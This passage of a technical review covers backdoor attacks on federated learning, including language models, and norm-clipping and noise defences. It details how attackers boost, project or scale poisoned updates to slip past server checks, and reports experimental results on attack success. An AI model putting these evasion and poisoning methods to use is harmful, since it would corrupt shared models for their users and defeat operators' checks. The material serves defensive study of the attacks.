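The same limit applies however the attacker made the update, whether with PGD, by clipping an unconstrained attack, or by picking random numbers. With equal client weights and a server learning rate of 1, the limit is M divided by the number of clients in the round.

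Aljumaily and colleagues prove the corresponding result for several attackers. If the server accepts updates from f attackers, together they can move the average by at most f · M divided by the number of accepted updates, in any direction. Rejecting honest clients weakens this guarantee because it reduces the divisor. With M = 3, three attackers among 30 accepted clients can move the model by at most 0.3, but if the server rejects ten of the honest clients, the maximum rises to 0.45.

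If the server weights clients by their number of examples, the attacker can also lower β by overstating its own number, which lets it move the shared model further. With M = 3, an attacker that gets half the total weight this way lowers β from 30 to 2 and can move the shared model by up to 1.5 instead of 0.1. Norm clipping does not prevent this, so the server also needs to fix or cap the weights.

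The limit applies to each round separately. An attacker that took part in 20 rounds and always pushed in the same direction could move the model 20 times as far as in one round, if honest clients did not undo its progress in between.

### A worked example

In an illustrative round, 30 clients have equal weight, the server learning rate is 1, and the attacker has trained without constraints until its backdoored model is a distance of 2 from the shared model. The server either accepts all updates unchanged or clips them to a maximum norm of M = 3.

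| What the attacker sends | Norm when sent | Norm after the server's check | Distance the shared model moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unboosted update, with or without clipping | 2 | 2 | 0.067 |
| Update boosted by 30, no clipping | 60 | 60 | 2 |
| Update boosted by 30, clipping at 3 | 60 | 3 | 0.1 |

Boosting moves the shared model 30 times as far as an unboosted update would, but clipping reduces this to 1.5 times. The attacker could have got the same result by boosting by a factor of 1.5.

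A distance of 0.1 is 5% of the way to the backdoored model. In the earlier example of the green car, moving that far would change the score for "car" from 5 to 4.8 and the score for "bird" from 1 to 1.3. The model would still output "car", because the label changes only after the model has moved 40% of the way. With a looser bound of M = 10, the model would move 0.33, or 17% of the way. That is five times as far as without boosting, but still too little to change the label in one round.

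The boost factor of 1.5 is the norm bound, M = 3, divided by the unboosted update's norm of 2. Under this bound, the attacker can scale the update only until its norm reaches M. If the unboosted update already had a norm of 3, the attacker would gain nothing by boosting it.

For this reason, Lycklama and colleagues recommend a bound close to the norm of honest updates, since a looser one allows larger boost factors. They conclude that a suitable bound reduces model poisoning to little more than data poisoning. Their reported result is weaker than that, since they report only that data poisoning achieved at least 60% of the backdoor accuracy of model poisoning on their two tasks. In the benchmark by Dao and colleagues, clipping reduced the success rate of the boosted single-round attack on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0.0%, but that of the repeated unboosted attack only from 58.2% to 48.9%.

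A norm bound leaves little to gain from boosting, so the attacker benefits more from choosing a backdoor that requires only a small change to the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues measured the update norm needed to plant different trigger sentences with a boost factor of 80. Training the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious" required a norm of 53.3. Replacing "is" with the rarer word "tastes" lowered the norm to 26.7, while keeping "is" and changing the target word to the rarer "palatable" raised it to 89.5. Dividing by 80 gives norms of about 0.67, 0.33 and 1.12 before boosting.

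### Why project during training?

An attacker could skip PGD, train without the norm limit, and then shrink the finished update to fit it. The shared model would move just as far as with PGD, but perhaps in a worse direction. Unconstrained training finds a direction that works at a distance of 2, and that direction may have little effect at a distance of 0.1.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and changing them by a and b raises the score for the false label by a + b². Because b is squared, it matters more than a for large changes and less for small ones. The best change of norm 2 is about (0.5, 1.94), which raises the score by 4.25. Scaling this change down to a norm of 0.1 gives about (0.025, 0.097), which raises the score by only 0.034. The best change of norm 0.1 is (0.1, 0), which raises the score by 0.1, about three times as much.

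PGD lets the attacker search for the better direction. After each projection, the attacker resumes training from a model inside the ball, where the loss reflects how well the backdoor and the main task work that close to the global model. Projecting only once, at the end, would only shrink a finished update.

Projection's advantage over shrinking depends on how strongly the model's behaviour curves between the two distances. If the score rose in proportion to the change, the same direction would be best at every distance and projection would gain nothing. Sun and colleagues tested the unconstrained attack without clipping and the projected attack within a bound, but did not compare projection with shrinking under the same bound, so their results do not show how much projection helped.

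### Other ways to stay within the limit

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already proposed two methods for avoiding detection. In train-and-scale, the attacker trains without a constraint until the backdoored model converges, then multiplies the update by

γ = S / ‖X − G‖

where X is the backdoored model, G is the shared model and S is the largest norm the server accepts, called M above. In the worked example, γ = 3/2 = 1.5. If X is further away than S, γ is less than 1 and the update shrinks. Fenaux and colleagues use a similar rule in their attack, scaling every malicious update directly to the server's threshold.

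Train-and-scale requires the attacker to know the limit but not β. It can overshoot when the backdoored model is very close to the shared model. At a distance of 0.05, the formula gives γ = 60, and in a round of 30 the shared model would move twice as far as the attacker intended. An attacker that knows β can avoid this by capping γ at β.

In constrain-and-scale, the attacker adds a penalty to the loss it minimises during training:

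L = α · L_class + (1 − α) · L_ano

L_class measures errors on the ordinary and backdoor examples, and L_ano measures how unusual the model would look to the server. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them. The penalty L_ano could be the distance from the shared model or represent a different check, such as a comparison of the two models' directions. This flexibility is the method's main advantage over PGD with a norm limit. However, the penalty discourages the attacker's model from moving too far without guaranteeing a particular norm, so the attacker has to tune α and the boost factor.

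Bagdasaryan and colleagues say that train-and-scale works better than constrain-and-scale against a server that checks only norms. They argue that unconstrained training makes the largest changes to the parameters that matter most for the backdoor, so scaling afterwards matters less. This counts against always constraining the attacker's training, although they compared train-and-scale with a penalty, not with PGD. They prefer constrain-and-scale for more sophisticated checks. In their test against a check on the cosine similarity between the submitted model and the shared one, which depends only on direction, constrain-and-scale achieved higher backdoor accuracy while keeping the submitted model less unusual.

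Wang and colleagues distinguish between PGD with and without model replacement. Without replacement, the attacker projects into a ball of radius M, the full limit, and sends the result unboosted. With replacement, the attacker uses a smaller ball and boosts the result, as in the attack by Sun and colleagues.

| Method | During training | Before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Train-and-scale | No constraint | Multiply by M divided by the update's norm |
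| Constrain-and-scale | Penalty for looking unusual | Multiply by a chosen boost factor |
| PGD without replacement | Project to within M of the shared model | Send unchanged |
| PGD with replacement | Project to within M/β of the shared model | Multiply by β |

In principle, both forms of PGD can move the shared model by the same maximum, M/β. With replacement, the attacker trains the model that the shared model will become if the honest updates cancel, so it can check that the backdoor works in that model. Without replacement, the attacker does not need to know β, but it trains a model up to M away from the current shared model, and averaging moves the shared model only a fraction of the way to it. The attacker then faces the same problem as when it shrinks a finished update.

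Wang and colleagues' settings do not match this ideal exactly. On CIFAR-10, with ten clients per round and a server limit of 2, they chose a radius of 2 without boosting and 0.1 with it. If all clients had equal weight, the unboosted attacker could move the shared model by up to 0.2 per round. The boosted attacker could move it by only 0.1, because its update would have a norm of 1, half the limit. On handwritten digits, with 30 clients and the same limit, the radii were 1.5 and 0.3. Boosting 0.3 by 30 gives a norm of 9, which must be reduced to 2, so the maximum movements would be 0.05 without boosting and 0.067 with it. The clients held different amounts of data, so the true figures would vary, but boosting did not give a large advantage in distance.

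### Could a better attack fit the same limit?

Sun and colleagues warn that boosted PGD may not be the best attack within a norm bound, even in a single round. They suggest that an attacker could construct the most harmful permitted update directly, without a separate boosting step. In that case, it would look for the update Δ that minimises

L(w(t) + Δ/β + h), subject to ‖Δ‖ ≤ M

where L is the attacker's loss and h is the honest clients' contribution to the shared model.

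If h is zero, this is the same search as before, because Δ/β can be any change of norm up to M/β. PGD is not guaranteed to find the most damaging point in the ball, because training a neural network can settle on a local optimum. A better method might find a more damaging point, but it could not move the model further.

A more serious problem is that h is not zero. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that clients' updates were almost at right angles to one another. If 29 honest updates each have norm 1 and are all at right angles to one another, their sum has norm √29, about 5.4, and moves the shared model by 5.4/30 = 0.18. An unconstrained attacker that moves the model by 2 can ignore this. An attacker limited to 0.1 moves the model less than the honest clients do, so the shared model will not end up very close to the one the attacker trained. The backdoor may still survive, because changes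 in unrelated directions do not cancel the attacker's contribution, but the attacker can no longer rely on having tested the final model.

Sun and colleagues add that an attacker who expects to take part in several rounds might do better by planning for all of them. Boosted PGD treats each round separately. A later attack called Anticipate, which Lycklama and colleagues tested, simulates future rounds while computing the update.

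## What happened when the two attacks were tested side by side?

Sun and colleagues ran the unconstrained and norm-bounded attacks on the same handwriting task, with the same numbers of attacker-controlled clients. The success of both attacks depended heavily on the number of these clients. A norm bound of 3 largely stopped the norm-bounded attack, but a bound of 5 did not.

Most of these results appear only in plots, so the original text gives the direction of each effect but rarely its size. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, write that the study found a fall in backdoor accuracy from 89% to 5% under a bound of 3. Those two accuracy figures are not in the original text and were probably read from the plot.

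### The handwriting task

The experiments used the digits in EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters that records who wrote each one. Each of 3,383 writers served as a client with about 100 images, so the data differed between clients, as real users' data do. The server drew 30 clients per round and applied the full average of their updates (η = 1). Each client trained for five passes over its images, in batches of 20, at a learning rate of 0.1. The model was a small five-layer network with two convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as strokes, one pooling layer, which condenses their output, and two dense layers, which use the result to classify the digit.

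For the backdoor, Sun and colleagues chose several writers, whom they called target clients, and had the attacker teach the model to read those writers' 7s as 1s. Other people's 7s did not have to change. The attacker also trained on correctly labelled digits, so in effect it taught the model to tell the chosen writers' 7s from everyone else's. Turning every 7 into a 1 would have been easier to notice, because about a tenth of all digits are 7s and main-task accuracy would have dropped by about ten percentage points.

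Honest clients in the newer experiments could hold correctly labelled copies of the images under attack, unlike those in the green-car experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues. This makes the attack harder, because honest training works against the backdoor. The setup is also closer to many real cases, since people who own green cars also photograph them and can label the pictures correctly.

### How many attackers, and how often

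Sun and colleagues tested both attacks at the same two levels of compromise. At the higher level, the attacker controlled 3.3% of the clients, which they give as 113 writers. At the lower level, it controlled 0.33%, or 11 writers. The norm-bounded attack in this comparison had a loose bound of M = 10. Both attacks targeted 30 writers, who had about 300 images of 7s in total.

They also tried two schedules at each level. In a random-sampling attack, the server draws clients as usual and the number of attackers varies from round to round. In a fixed-frequency attack, exactly one attacker appears every f rounds, where

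f = 1 / (ε · C · K)

Here ε is the share of clients the attacker controls and C · K is the number of clients per round. With 30 clients per round, a share of 3.3% gives one attacker every round, and 0.33% gives one every ten rounds. For a given ε, the two schedules therefore supply the same number of attackers on average and differ only in how they space them.

The attack schedule made little difference. Fixed-frequency attacks were slightly more effective. Sun and colleagues used them for all their remaining experiments, partly to favour the attacker and partly because they make it easier to see in a plot which rounds contained an attack.

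The share of compromised clients mattered much more. Both attacks became less successful as the share fell below about 1%. The main plots compare only 3.3% and 0.33%, so 1% is a rough threshold. Sun and colleagues concluded that an attacker needs many compromised clients for reasonable success, even against an undefended server.

That conclusion is compatible with the almost 100% backdoor accuracy that Bagdasaryan and colleagues achieved with a single boosted update, because they required the backdoor to work for only one round. The plots of Sun and colleagues include the cumulative mean of backdoor accuracy, which stays low if the backdoor works right after each attack and then fades for nine rounds. Their honest clients also had correctly labelled 7s, which would be expected to make the backdoor fade faster.

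### More target writers made the backdoor harder

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues kept the norm bound at 10 and targeted 10, 20, 30 or 50 writers. The more writers the attacker targeted, the harder it was to plant the backdoor. Each writer had roughly ten 7s, so the number of target images ranged from about 100 to about 500.

They give two reasons. A network of fixed size has limited room for exceptions, so adding more without harming the main task gets harder. With more target writers, honest clients also hold more correctly labelled examples of the targeted images, and training on them repairs the model.

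Repairs could become more frequent as the number of target writers grows. If the target writers take part as honest clients, a server that draws 30 of 3,383 clients per round will pick one of 10 target writers roughly once every 11 rounds, or one of 50 about every second round. Other clients' 7s probably also help with the repairs, because they resemble the targets and carry the correct label.

The experiment cannot separate the two reasons, since adding a target writer both uses more of the network's capacity and adds correctly labelled images to the honest clients' data. Removing those images from the honest clients' data would isolate the first reason. Keeping the same targets but giving correctly labelled copies of their images to more honest clients would isolate the second. The distinction matters for other backdoors because an attacker who chooses inputs that no honest client has would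 avoid the honest clients' corrections but would still have to fit the backdoor into the network.

### Norm bounds of 3, 5 and 10

Sun and colleagues tested the defence with one attacker in every round. This is a demanding condition, because the same share of attackers in a system with ten million phones would be more than 300,000 phones. The table shows the three bounds they compared. The last column compares each bound with 2, the norm that most honest updates stayed below.

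| Norm bound M | Limit before boosting by 30 | Outcome | Bound divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | Attack largely stopped, almost no effect on the main task | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.17 | Not enough to stop the attack | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.33 | Looser still, used as the setting for the other experiments | 5 |

The tightest bound did little harm to normal training because nearly all honest updates were short enough to pass it unchanged. Even after boosting, the attacker could submit an update at most 1.5 times as long as a fairly long honest one.

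The attack failed with a bound of 3 and succeeded with a bound of 5, although the larger bound let the attacker move the shared model only about 0.07 further per round (0.17 instead of 0.1). The attacker strengthened the backdoor a little in every round, and the honest clients removed some of it. They could apparently undo the attack fast enough when the limit was 0.1, but not when it was 0.17. The threshold for this task lies somewhere between the two bounds, and three settings are too few to locate it more exactly.

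The right bound would also depend on the conditions. If the attacker appeared only every tenth round, honest clients would have nine rounds between attacks to repair the model, so a looser bound might suffice. A backdoor that honest clients' data did not contradict would fade more slowly and might require a tighter bound. Sun and colleagues offer no rule for choosing the bound and call finding one an open problem.

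### Adding noise to a loose bound

For the bound of 5, they also added a small random number to each parameter after clipping, drawn from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). This method comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that a trained model reveals little about any one participant. They wanted only enough noise to disturb the attack, and a meaningful privacy guarantee usually takes much more, so they called their version weak differential privacy.

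The noise reduced the backdoor's success further than clipping had, without much harm to overall performance. Sun and colleagues do not explain why the backdoor suffered more than the main task. A likely reason is that noise damages both, but 29 honest clients repair the main task in every round, while a single attacker limited to a movement of 0.17 has to repair the backdoor.

The amount of noise is uncertain. The paper's text gives 0.025 as the variance, but the plot's caption gives σ = 0.025, and σ normally stands for the standard deviation. If 0.025 is the variance, the standard deviation is its square root, about 0.16, which is more than six times 0.025.

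The two readings imply very different amounts of noise across a whole network. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each of d parameters has a typical norm of σ√d. In a hypothetical model with a million parameters, that would be 25 on one reading and 158 on the other. Both are far larger than the norm of a clipped update. The model can tolerate this much noise only because the noise points in a random direction, so almost none of it lines up with the changes that matter.

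A second ambiguity is whether Sun and colleagues added the noise to every client's update or once to the average. They write only that they added it to each coordinate. If each of 30 updates received its own noise, averaging would shrink the noise's standard deviation by a factor of √30, about 5.5. Anyone repeating the test would have to resolve both ambiguities, presumably from the code released with the paper.

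### One small network, one attack and one kind of target

The paper's conclusions are more cautious than its title. Sun and colleagues wrote that norm bounding "may be a valid defense for current backdoor attacks", and the design of their study justifies that caution.

All the experiments used one small network, a five-layer digit classifier. Other researchers had conjectured that backdoors occupy a neural network's spare capacity, and Sun and colleagues name the effect of capacity as an open question. If the conjecture is right, a larger network could hold a backdoor for more target writers with less harm to the main task, and results from the small classifier would understate the risk to a large language or image model. The experiments do not test this because they varied only the number of targets, not the size of the network.

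The experiments also tested the defence against only one attack that stays within the bound, boosted PGD. Lycklama and colleagues later tested PGD, Anticipate and Neurotoxin, which confines the backdoor to parameters that honest clients rarely change. The attacks aimed to make the model classify 7s as 1s. The federation was the same size, with 3,383 clients and 30 per round, but used a different small network. A bound of 4 stopped all three methods when the attacker took part in a single round. When the attacker took part in every round, a bound of 1 worked, but a bound of 10 was too loose.

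These results support the finding that a suitable bound protects against this backdoor, even when the attacker uses a newer method. They give less support to any particular value for the bound, because the same value can be tight for one network and loose for another. The norms of honest updates depend on the model, the learning rate and the data.

Every target in the original study was also a common digit. Honest clients had thousands of correctly labelled 7s, so the attacker had to overcome their updates in every round. The study therefore cannot show how well the same norm bound would work against a backdoor on rare inputs, which honest clients almost never see.

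### The same defences on other data

Naseri and colleagues set out to reproduce the EMNIST experiment and extend it to three more datasets. They mainly studied whether full differential privacy could resist both backdoors and attacks on privacy, but they also tested norm bounding alone and weak differential privacy, which adds noise to it. They reported numerical results averaged over five runs of 300 rounds each.

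The EMNIST test was similar to the original but not identical. It had 2,400 clients with 100 images each, and the server selected 24 clients per round, always including one attacker. It also used a different backdoor, in which the attacker changed the bottom-right pixel of an image from black to white and labelled the image as 0. Honest clients presumably had few images with a white pixel there, so their data did not contradict the backdoor the way correctly labelled 7s did in the original test.

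Without a defence, backdoor accuracy reached about 88%, and main-task accuracy fell only from 94% to 92%. A bound of 3 reduced backdoor accuracy to 7%, and a bound of 5 reduced it to 37%. Adding noise to the bound of 5 brought it down to 16%. Main-task accuracy stayed around 90% with norm bounding, and the noise hardly changed it. (They describe their noise as having "variance σ = 0.025", which carries the original ambiguity over into the reproduction.)

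The reproduction agrees well with the first study. In both, a bound of 3 worked, a bound of 5 was too loose by itself, and noise helped. The reproduction also extends the result to an added-pattern backdoor. However, it may be a less demanding test in one respect, because its attacker may not have adapted to the bound as the earlier one did. Naseri and colleagues describe their attack as model replacement and do not mention projected training.

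Results on the other datasets were less encouraging. On CIFAR-10, the attacker made the model label red cars as cats. On Reddit posts, the attacker taught a next-word model to finish three sentences about London with chosen words, such as "sunny" for the weather. On Sentiment140, which contains 1.6 million tweets, the attacker made a classifier treat tweets containing "I feel great" as negative. One attacker again took part in every round, among about 10 clients on CIFAR-10 and Reddit and about 100 on Sentiment140.

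| Dataset | Norm bound | Backdoor accuracy, no defence | With norm bound | With norm bound and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST | 3 | 88% | 7% | not reported |
| EMNIST | 5 | 88% | 37% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 90% | 26% | 14% |
| Reddit, three sentences | 10 | 83%, 78%, 81% | 62%, 60%, 70% | 57%, 55%, 60% |
| Sentiment140 | 15 | 95% | 43% | 35% |

On Reddit, norm bounding reduced the backdoor's success rate by at most a quarter, and the attacker's word still appeared in well over half of the trigger sentences. Adding noise lowered the success rate by only another 5 to 10 percentage points and reduced main-task accuracy from 20% to 17%, a noticeable loss from such a low starting point. On Sentiment140, the bound cut backdoor accuracy by more than half, to 43%, which is still far above the 7% on EMNIST.

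These figures do not establish that norm bounding fails on text. Naseri and colleagues report only one bound for each dataset other than EMNIST and do not give the norms of honest updates, so the bounds of 10 and 15 may have been too loose. Norm bounding would have looked like a partial failure on EMNIST too if they had tried only the bound of 5. The Reddit clients also trained at a learning rate of 6.0, compared with 0.1 for the image clients, so a bound of 10 may not be equally strict for the two models.

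The number of clients per round explains only part of the pattern. With about ten equally weighted clients and a bound of 10, one attacker could move the Reddit model by up to 1.0 per round. On EMNIST, with 24 clients and a bound of 3, the limit was 0.125. But the limit on CIFAR-10 was also 1.0, and backdoor accuracy still fell to 26%. These distances can't be compared directly because the networks differ too much. The type of backdoor may also matter, since few Reddit users would have posts that contradicted a particular sentence about London.

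In a second set of runs, Naseri and colleagues increased the number of attackers. On EMNIST, half of the 100 clients were malicious and every client took part in every round. A bound of 5 lowered backdoor accuracy from about 98% to 47%. On CIFAR-10, with the same share of attackers and a bound of 10, backdoor accuracy fell less, from about 85% to 68%. This time the defence also visibly reduced main-task accuracy, from 96% to 91% on EMNIST and from 86% to 78% on CIFAR-10. Each EMNIST client in these runs had 2,400 images instead of 100. More training per round usually produces longer updates, so the bound of 5 may have clipped honest clients' updates much more than before.

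The contrast between the attacks was even sharper when Dao and colleagues tested them on handwritten digits and letters from 3,550 writers than it was on CIFAR-10. Norm clipping cut the success rate of their boosted single-round attack from 87.6% to 0.5%, but it did not weaken the repeated unboosted attack, which succeeded 66.9% of the time with clipping and 65.2% without.

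## How do the number of attackers and the frequency of attack affect success?

An attacker may need only one round if it can send an update of any norm, but if the norm is bounded, it can move the shared model only slightly in each round and so depends on taking part often. Because the server usually picks clients at random, how often an attacker takes part depends largely on the share of clients it controls.

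### How often the server draws an attacker

If the attacker controls a share ε of all clients and the server draws n clients per round, a round contains ε · n attackers on average. When there are many more clients than the server draws, the chance that a round contains no attacker is about

(1 − ε)^n

At the higher of the two levels that Sun and colleagues tested, ε is 3.3% and n is 30. Each round then has 0.99 attackers on average, but about 37% of rounds (0.967^30) have none. Another 37% have exactly one, and the remaining 26% have two or more.

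At the lower level of 0.33%, about 91% of rounds contain no attacker. The gaps between attacks average about ten rounds but vary a lot, and the chance that 20 rounds in a row pass without an attack is about 14%.

The fixed-frequency schedule removes this irregularity. Its interval, f = 1/(ε · n), is one divided by the average number of attackers per round, so both schedules produce the same number of attacks over time.

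### Accumulation and forgetting

A simple model shows why frequency matters. It is illustrative, and its numbers do not come from an experiment. Let d(t) be the distance that the shared model has moved towards the backdoor by the end of round t. Honest training keeps a fraction ρ of that distance in each round, and each attack adds a:

d(t) = ρ · d(t−1) + a

In rounds without an attack, a is zero. For one norm-bounded attacker, a is at most M/β, which is 0.1 when M = 3 and β = 30. Suppose ρ = 0.9, so honest training undoes a tenth of the displacement each round.

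If the attacker takes part in every round, the displacement grows from 0.1 to 0.19 to 0.27 and settles at a/(1 − ρ) = 1.0. At that point, honest training removes 0.1 per round, as much as the attacker adds.

If the attacker takes part in every tenth round, only 35% of the displacement remains from one attack to the next. The peaks settle at a/(1 − ρ^10) = 0.15, and the displacement falls to 0.06 before the next attack. The displacement averages a/(10(1 − ρ)) = 0.1, a tenth of the level under constant attack.

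In the earlier worked example, the backdoored model was 2 away, and the label of a green car changed after 40% of that distance, or 0.8. A bounded attacker participating in every round would move the model that far in the sixteenth round, but one participating in every tenth round never would. An unconstrained attacker would move the model by 2 at once, and the displacement would stay above 0.8 for eight more rounds. If it replaced the model every tenth round, the backdoor would work in nine rounds out of ten.

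The model also suggests how a bound of 3 could stop an attack that succeeds under a bound of 5. The attack needs a displacement of 0.8, and with ρ = 0.85 the final displacement is 0.67 under a bound of 3 and 1.11 under a bound of 5. The average displacement depends on the average number of attacks, not their spacing, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that the two schedules gave similar results.

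A higher server learning rate increases the attacker's contribution and the honest corrections in the same proportion. In the model, the displacement settles at the same level but reaches it sooner and fades sooner after the last attack. This fits what Dao and colleagues observed at higher rates. They recommend a rate between 0.4 and 0.6 as a compromise.

### Forgetting in real models

How long a backdoor survives honest training depends on when the attacker inserts it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their Reddit word-prediction model for 10,000 rounds and made single boosted attacks at different points, each training the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". Backdoors inserted in the earliest rounds soon disappeared, but those inserted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

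Early honest updates overwrite the backdoor, whereas later ones mostly cancel. In the simple model, ρ would rise towards 1 as training converges.

This pattern favours the attacker if the operator keeps training the model after release, because most chances to attack then come late in training. Early attacks can still do harm, since people may start using a model before it has converged.

On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy fell soon after the single attack, then rose again without another one. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker's low learning rate finds a backdoored model close to the current shared model, and that most models immediately around the backdoored one lack the backdoor. Honest participants' training first moves the shared model away, but often later brings it back to one with the backdoor. An attacker could avoid the initial drop by using a higher learning rate,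 but the update would be more conspicuous.

The word-prediction model showed no such drop. About 94% of its parameters are word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent individual words, and a client changes only the embeddings of words in its own data. One backdoor, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", faded comparatively fast but still worked for more than 20 rounds after a single attack.

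Wang and colleagues set the frequency of attack directly, from one every 100 rounds to one every round. In a separate test, attackers made up between 0.5% and 5% of all clients, and the server selected clients at random. Their CIFAR-10 task had 200 clients, with ten selected per round, so those shares would mean an average of one attack every 20 rounds and one every two rounds. In both tests, less frequent attacks planted the backdoor more slowly, but even the least frequent succeeded if training went on long enough.

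The simple model can allow for this, even though it seems to hold an infrequent attacker to a low ceiling however long the attack continues, because the ceiling depends strongly on ρ. Wang and colleagues targeted rare inputs that honest clients did not have, which may have kept ρ high. With ρ = 0.999 and a = 0.1, one attack every 100 rounds would produce an average displacement of 1.0, the same as constant attack when ρ = 0.9, but reaching it would take thousands of rounds.

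### Several attackers in the same round

With equal weights and a server learning rate of 1, k norm-bounded attackers can together move the shared model by up to k · M/n. Since k is ε · n on average, the average movement per round is at most

ε · M

The number of clients per round has no net effect, because a larger round contains more attackers but dilutes each attacker's update more. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise report that it did not affect robustness in their tests of untargeted attacks.

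In practice, the attackers' updates may not add up fully. Dao and colleagues found that two methods for making backdoors last longer worked less well when the malicious clients trained on different data, because their updates pointed in different directions. However, each extra attacker in a round replaces an honest client, which weakens the honest clients' correction.

Lycklama and colleagues measured the effect of having more attackers in each round. Without a norm bound, one attacker in every round kept backdoor accuracy above 95% on handwritten digits and above 80% on CIFAR-10. They then set the bound at 1.5 times the median norm of the clients' updates and increased the number of attackers. These attackers used Anticipate, which simulates future rounds, and divided one scaled update among themselves.

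| Task | Clients per round | Attack mostly failed | Backdoor accuracy above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 7s as 1s | 30 | Up to 6.6% of the round (2 attackers) | 26.7% (8 attackers) |
| CIFAR-10, green cars as birds | 40 | Up to 5% (2 attackers) | 50% (20 attackers) |

Scaling updates mattered less as the attackers' share grew. In these tests, data poisoning kept at least 60% of model poisoning's backdoor accuracy, so if model poisoning reached 50%, data poisoning would reach at least 30%. The gap is no larger because an honest client's typical update already has two thirds of the permitted norm, so an attacker can scale an update of that size by at most 1.5 times.

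An attack in a single round can also succeed despite a norm bound if enough clients are malicious. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on word prediction, using clipping and added noise, with 1,000 clients per round. The attack remained effective when at least 50 of them (5%) were malicious, though it worked much better for some sentences than for others.

Their measurements of update size make this result plausible. The "delicious" backdoor required a movement of about 0.67. If the server applied the full average, 50 attackers among 1,000 clients would each have to send an update 20 times as large, or 13.3, within the limit of 15 the team used in some of these tests. The "palatable" backdoor required 1.12, so each attacker would have to send 22.4, which the server would clip. For five of the team's ten sentences, the backdoored model exceeded the limit of 15.

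### One round against many

Dao and colleagues used the same share of malicious clients in their single-round and repeated attacks, but in the single-round attack all of those clients took part in the same round. On CIFAR-10, random selection would pick exactly those ten clients about once in 17 trillion rounds.

In the repeated, unboosted attack, the server selected about one attacker per round on CIFAR-10 and three on the handwritten characters. The table shows how well this attack worked during its 300 rounds and in the 300 honest rounds that followed.

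| Task | Server's rule | Success rate, last 30 rounds of attack | Highest rate | Rounds above 50% afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Plain averaging | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 |
| CIFAR-10 | Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 |
| Handwritten characters | Plain averaging | 65.2% | 67.9% | 48 |
| Handwritten characters | Norm clipping | 66.9% | 69.1% | 51 |

A higher success rate during the attack did not mean a longer-lasting backdoor. The attack on handwritten characters succeeded more often than the one on CIFAR-10 while the attacks continued, but its effect disappeared much sooner. When the server combined updates with a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, the success rate on CIFAR-10 rose to 82.6%, but the backdoor's duration fell to 20 rounds.

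Clipping also halved the backdoor's lifetime on CIFAR-10. This may overstate clipping's effect, because the success rates with and without it were close to the 50% threshold, so a small change in success rate could lengthen or shorten the lifetime by many rounds.

### More attackers or a divided trigger?

In a distributed backdoor attack, each malicious client trains on only one piece of the trigger, such as one of four small bars, and the attacker later shows the model the full trigger. Earlier work had compared four attackers holding one piece each with a single attacker holding the full trigger, and credited the four attackers' better result to splitting the trigger. Lian and colleagues added the missing case of four attackers who each use the full trigger.

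Most tests used 100 clients, ten per round, without boosting the malicious updates. Under random sampling, the server could select the attackers in any of 200 rounds. Under a second schedule, the attackers took part in all of 20 consecutive rounds. Each attacker sent about 20 updates under both schedules. The table gives the average success rate at the end of the attack and after another 100 rounds with only honest clients.

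| Task and schedule | One attacker, full trigger | Four attackers, full trigger | Four attackers, one piece each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18), random over 200 rounds | 51.5%, then 17.2% | 87.0%, then 53.2% | 86.4%, then 43.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet-18), every round for 20 rounds | 74.0%, then 15.8% | 92.0%, then 32.0% | 92.4%, then 26.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small network), random over 200 rounds | 29.9%, then 19.0% | 94.4%, then 79.3% | 40.6%, then 25.3% |
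| Fashion-MNIST (small network), every round for 20 rounds | 41.8%, then 11.5% | 98.5%, then 43.7% | 78.0%, then 22.5% |

Across all settings, including some with 14 attackers, adding attackers raised the average success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points. Dividing the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when divided and undivided triggers had equal tuning. Divided triggers did worse on Fashion-MNIST mostly because the attackers did too little local training, and the deficit disappeared when they trained for six passes instead of two. Division helped most when the researchers moved the pieces of the trigger to the corners of the image.

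Timing also affects how long a backdoor lasts. On CIFAR-10, four attackers had a higher success rate immediately after attacking in 20 consecutive rounds than after the server spread their updates over 200 rounds. But 100 rounds after the attack ended, the consecutive schedule had a much lower success rate than the spread-out one. The simple model with a constant ρ cannot produce this reversal. Slow, repeated exposure may embed a backdoor more firmly, or the backdoor may last longer because the 200-round attack ended later in training, when honest updates are less disruptive. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

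Another test, with boosted updates on CIFAR-10, separated the effect of the number of attackers from that of the number of attacks. It compared three setups: four attackers that injected the full trigger one after another, in rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7; a single attacker that injected it once, in round 7; and a single attacker that injected it in all four rounds. All three had success rates of 90% to 98% after the last injection. After 100 honest rounds, the success rate with four attackers was 22.8 points higher than with the single injection, but within 6.1 points of the rate with one attacker injecting four times. Most of the gain in durability therefore came from repeating the attack, which one client could do if the server selected it often enough.

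Repeated attacks without boosting also sometimes worked despite clipping. Lian and colleagues clipped updates to the median norm of honest updates and added a little noise. The success rate of four attackers using the full trigger fell from 87.0% to 71.5% on CIFAR-10, but from 92.0% to 0.4% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

### How many clients could a real attacker control?

Most of these experiments gave the attacker far more clients than it could probably obtain in a large deployment. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could control up to about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The model poisoning figure is lower because the attacker must break into the device rather than just influence the data on it.

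Their argument is mainly about cost. An attacker could buy phones for about $25 each and unlock them, rent a network of hijacked devices, or compromise a popular app. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware checks and pay engineers to keep the code working as the training software changed. With that much access, the attacker could earn more from stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the company that makes the app might control a tenth of the clients or more, but would probably control the server too.

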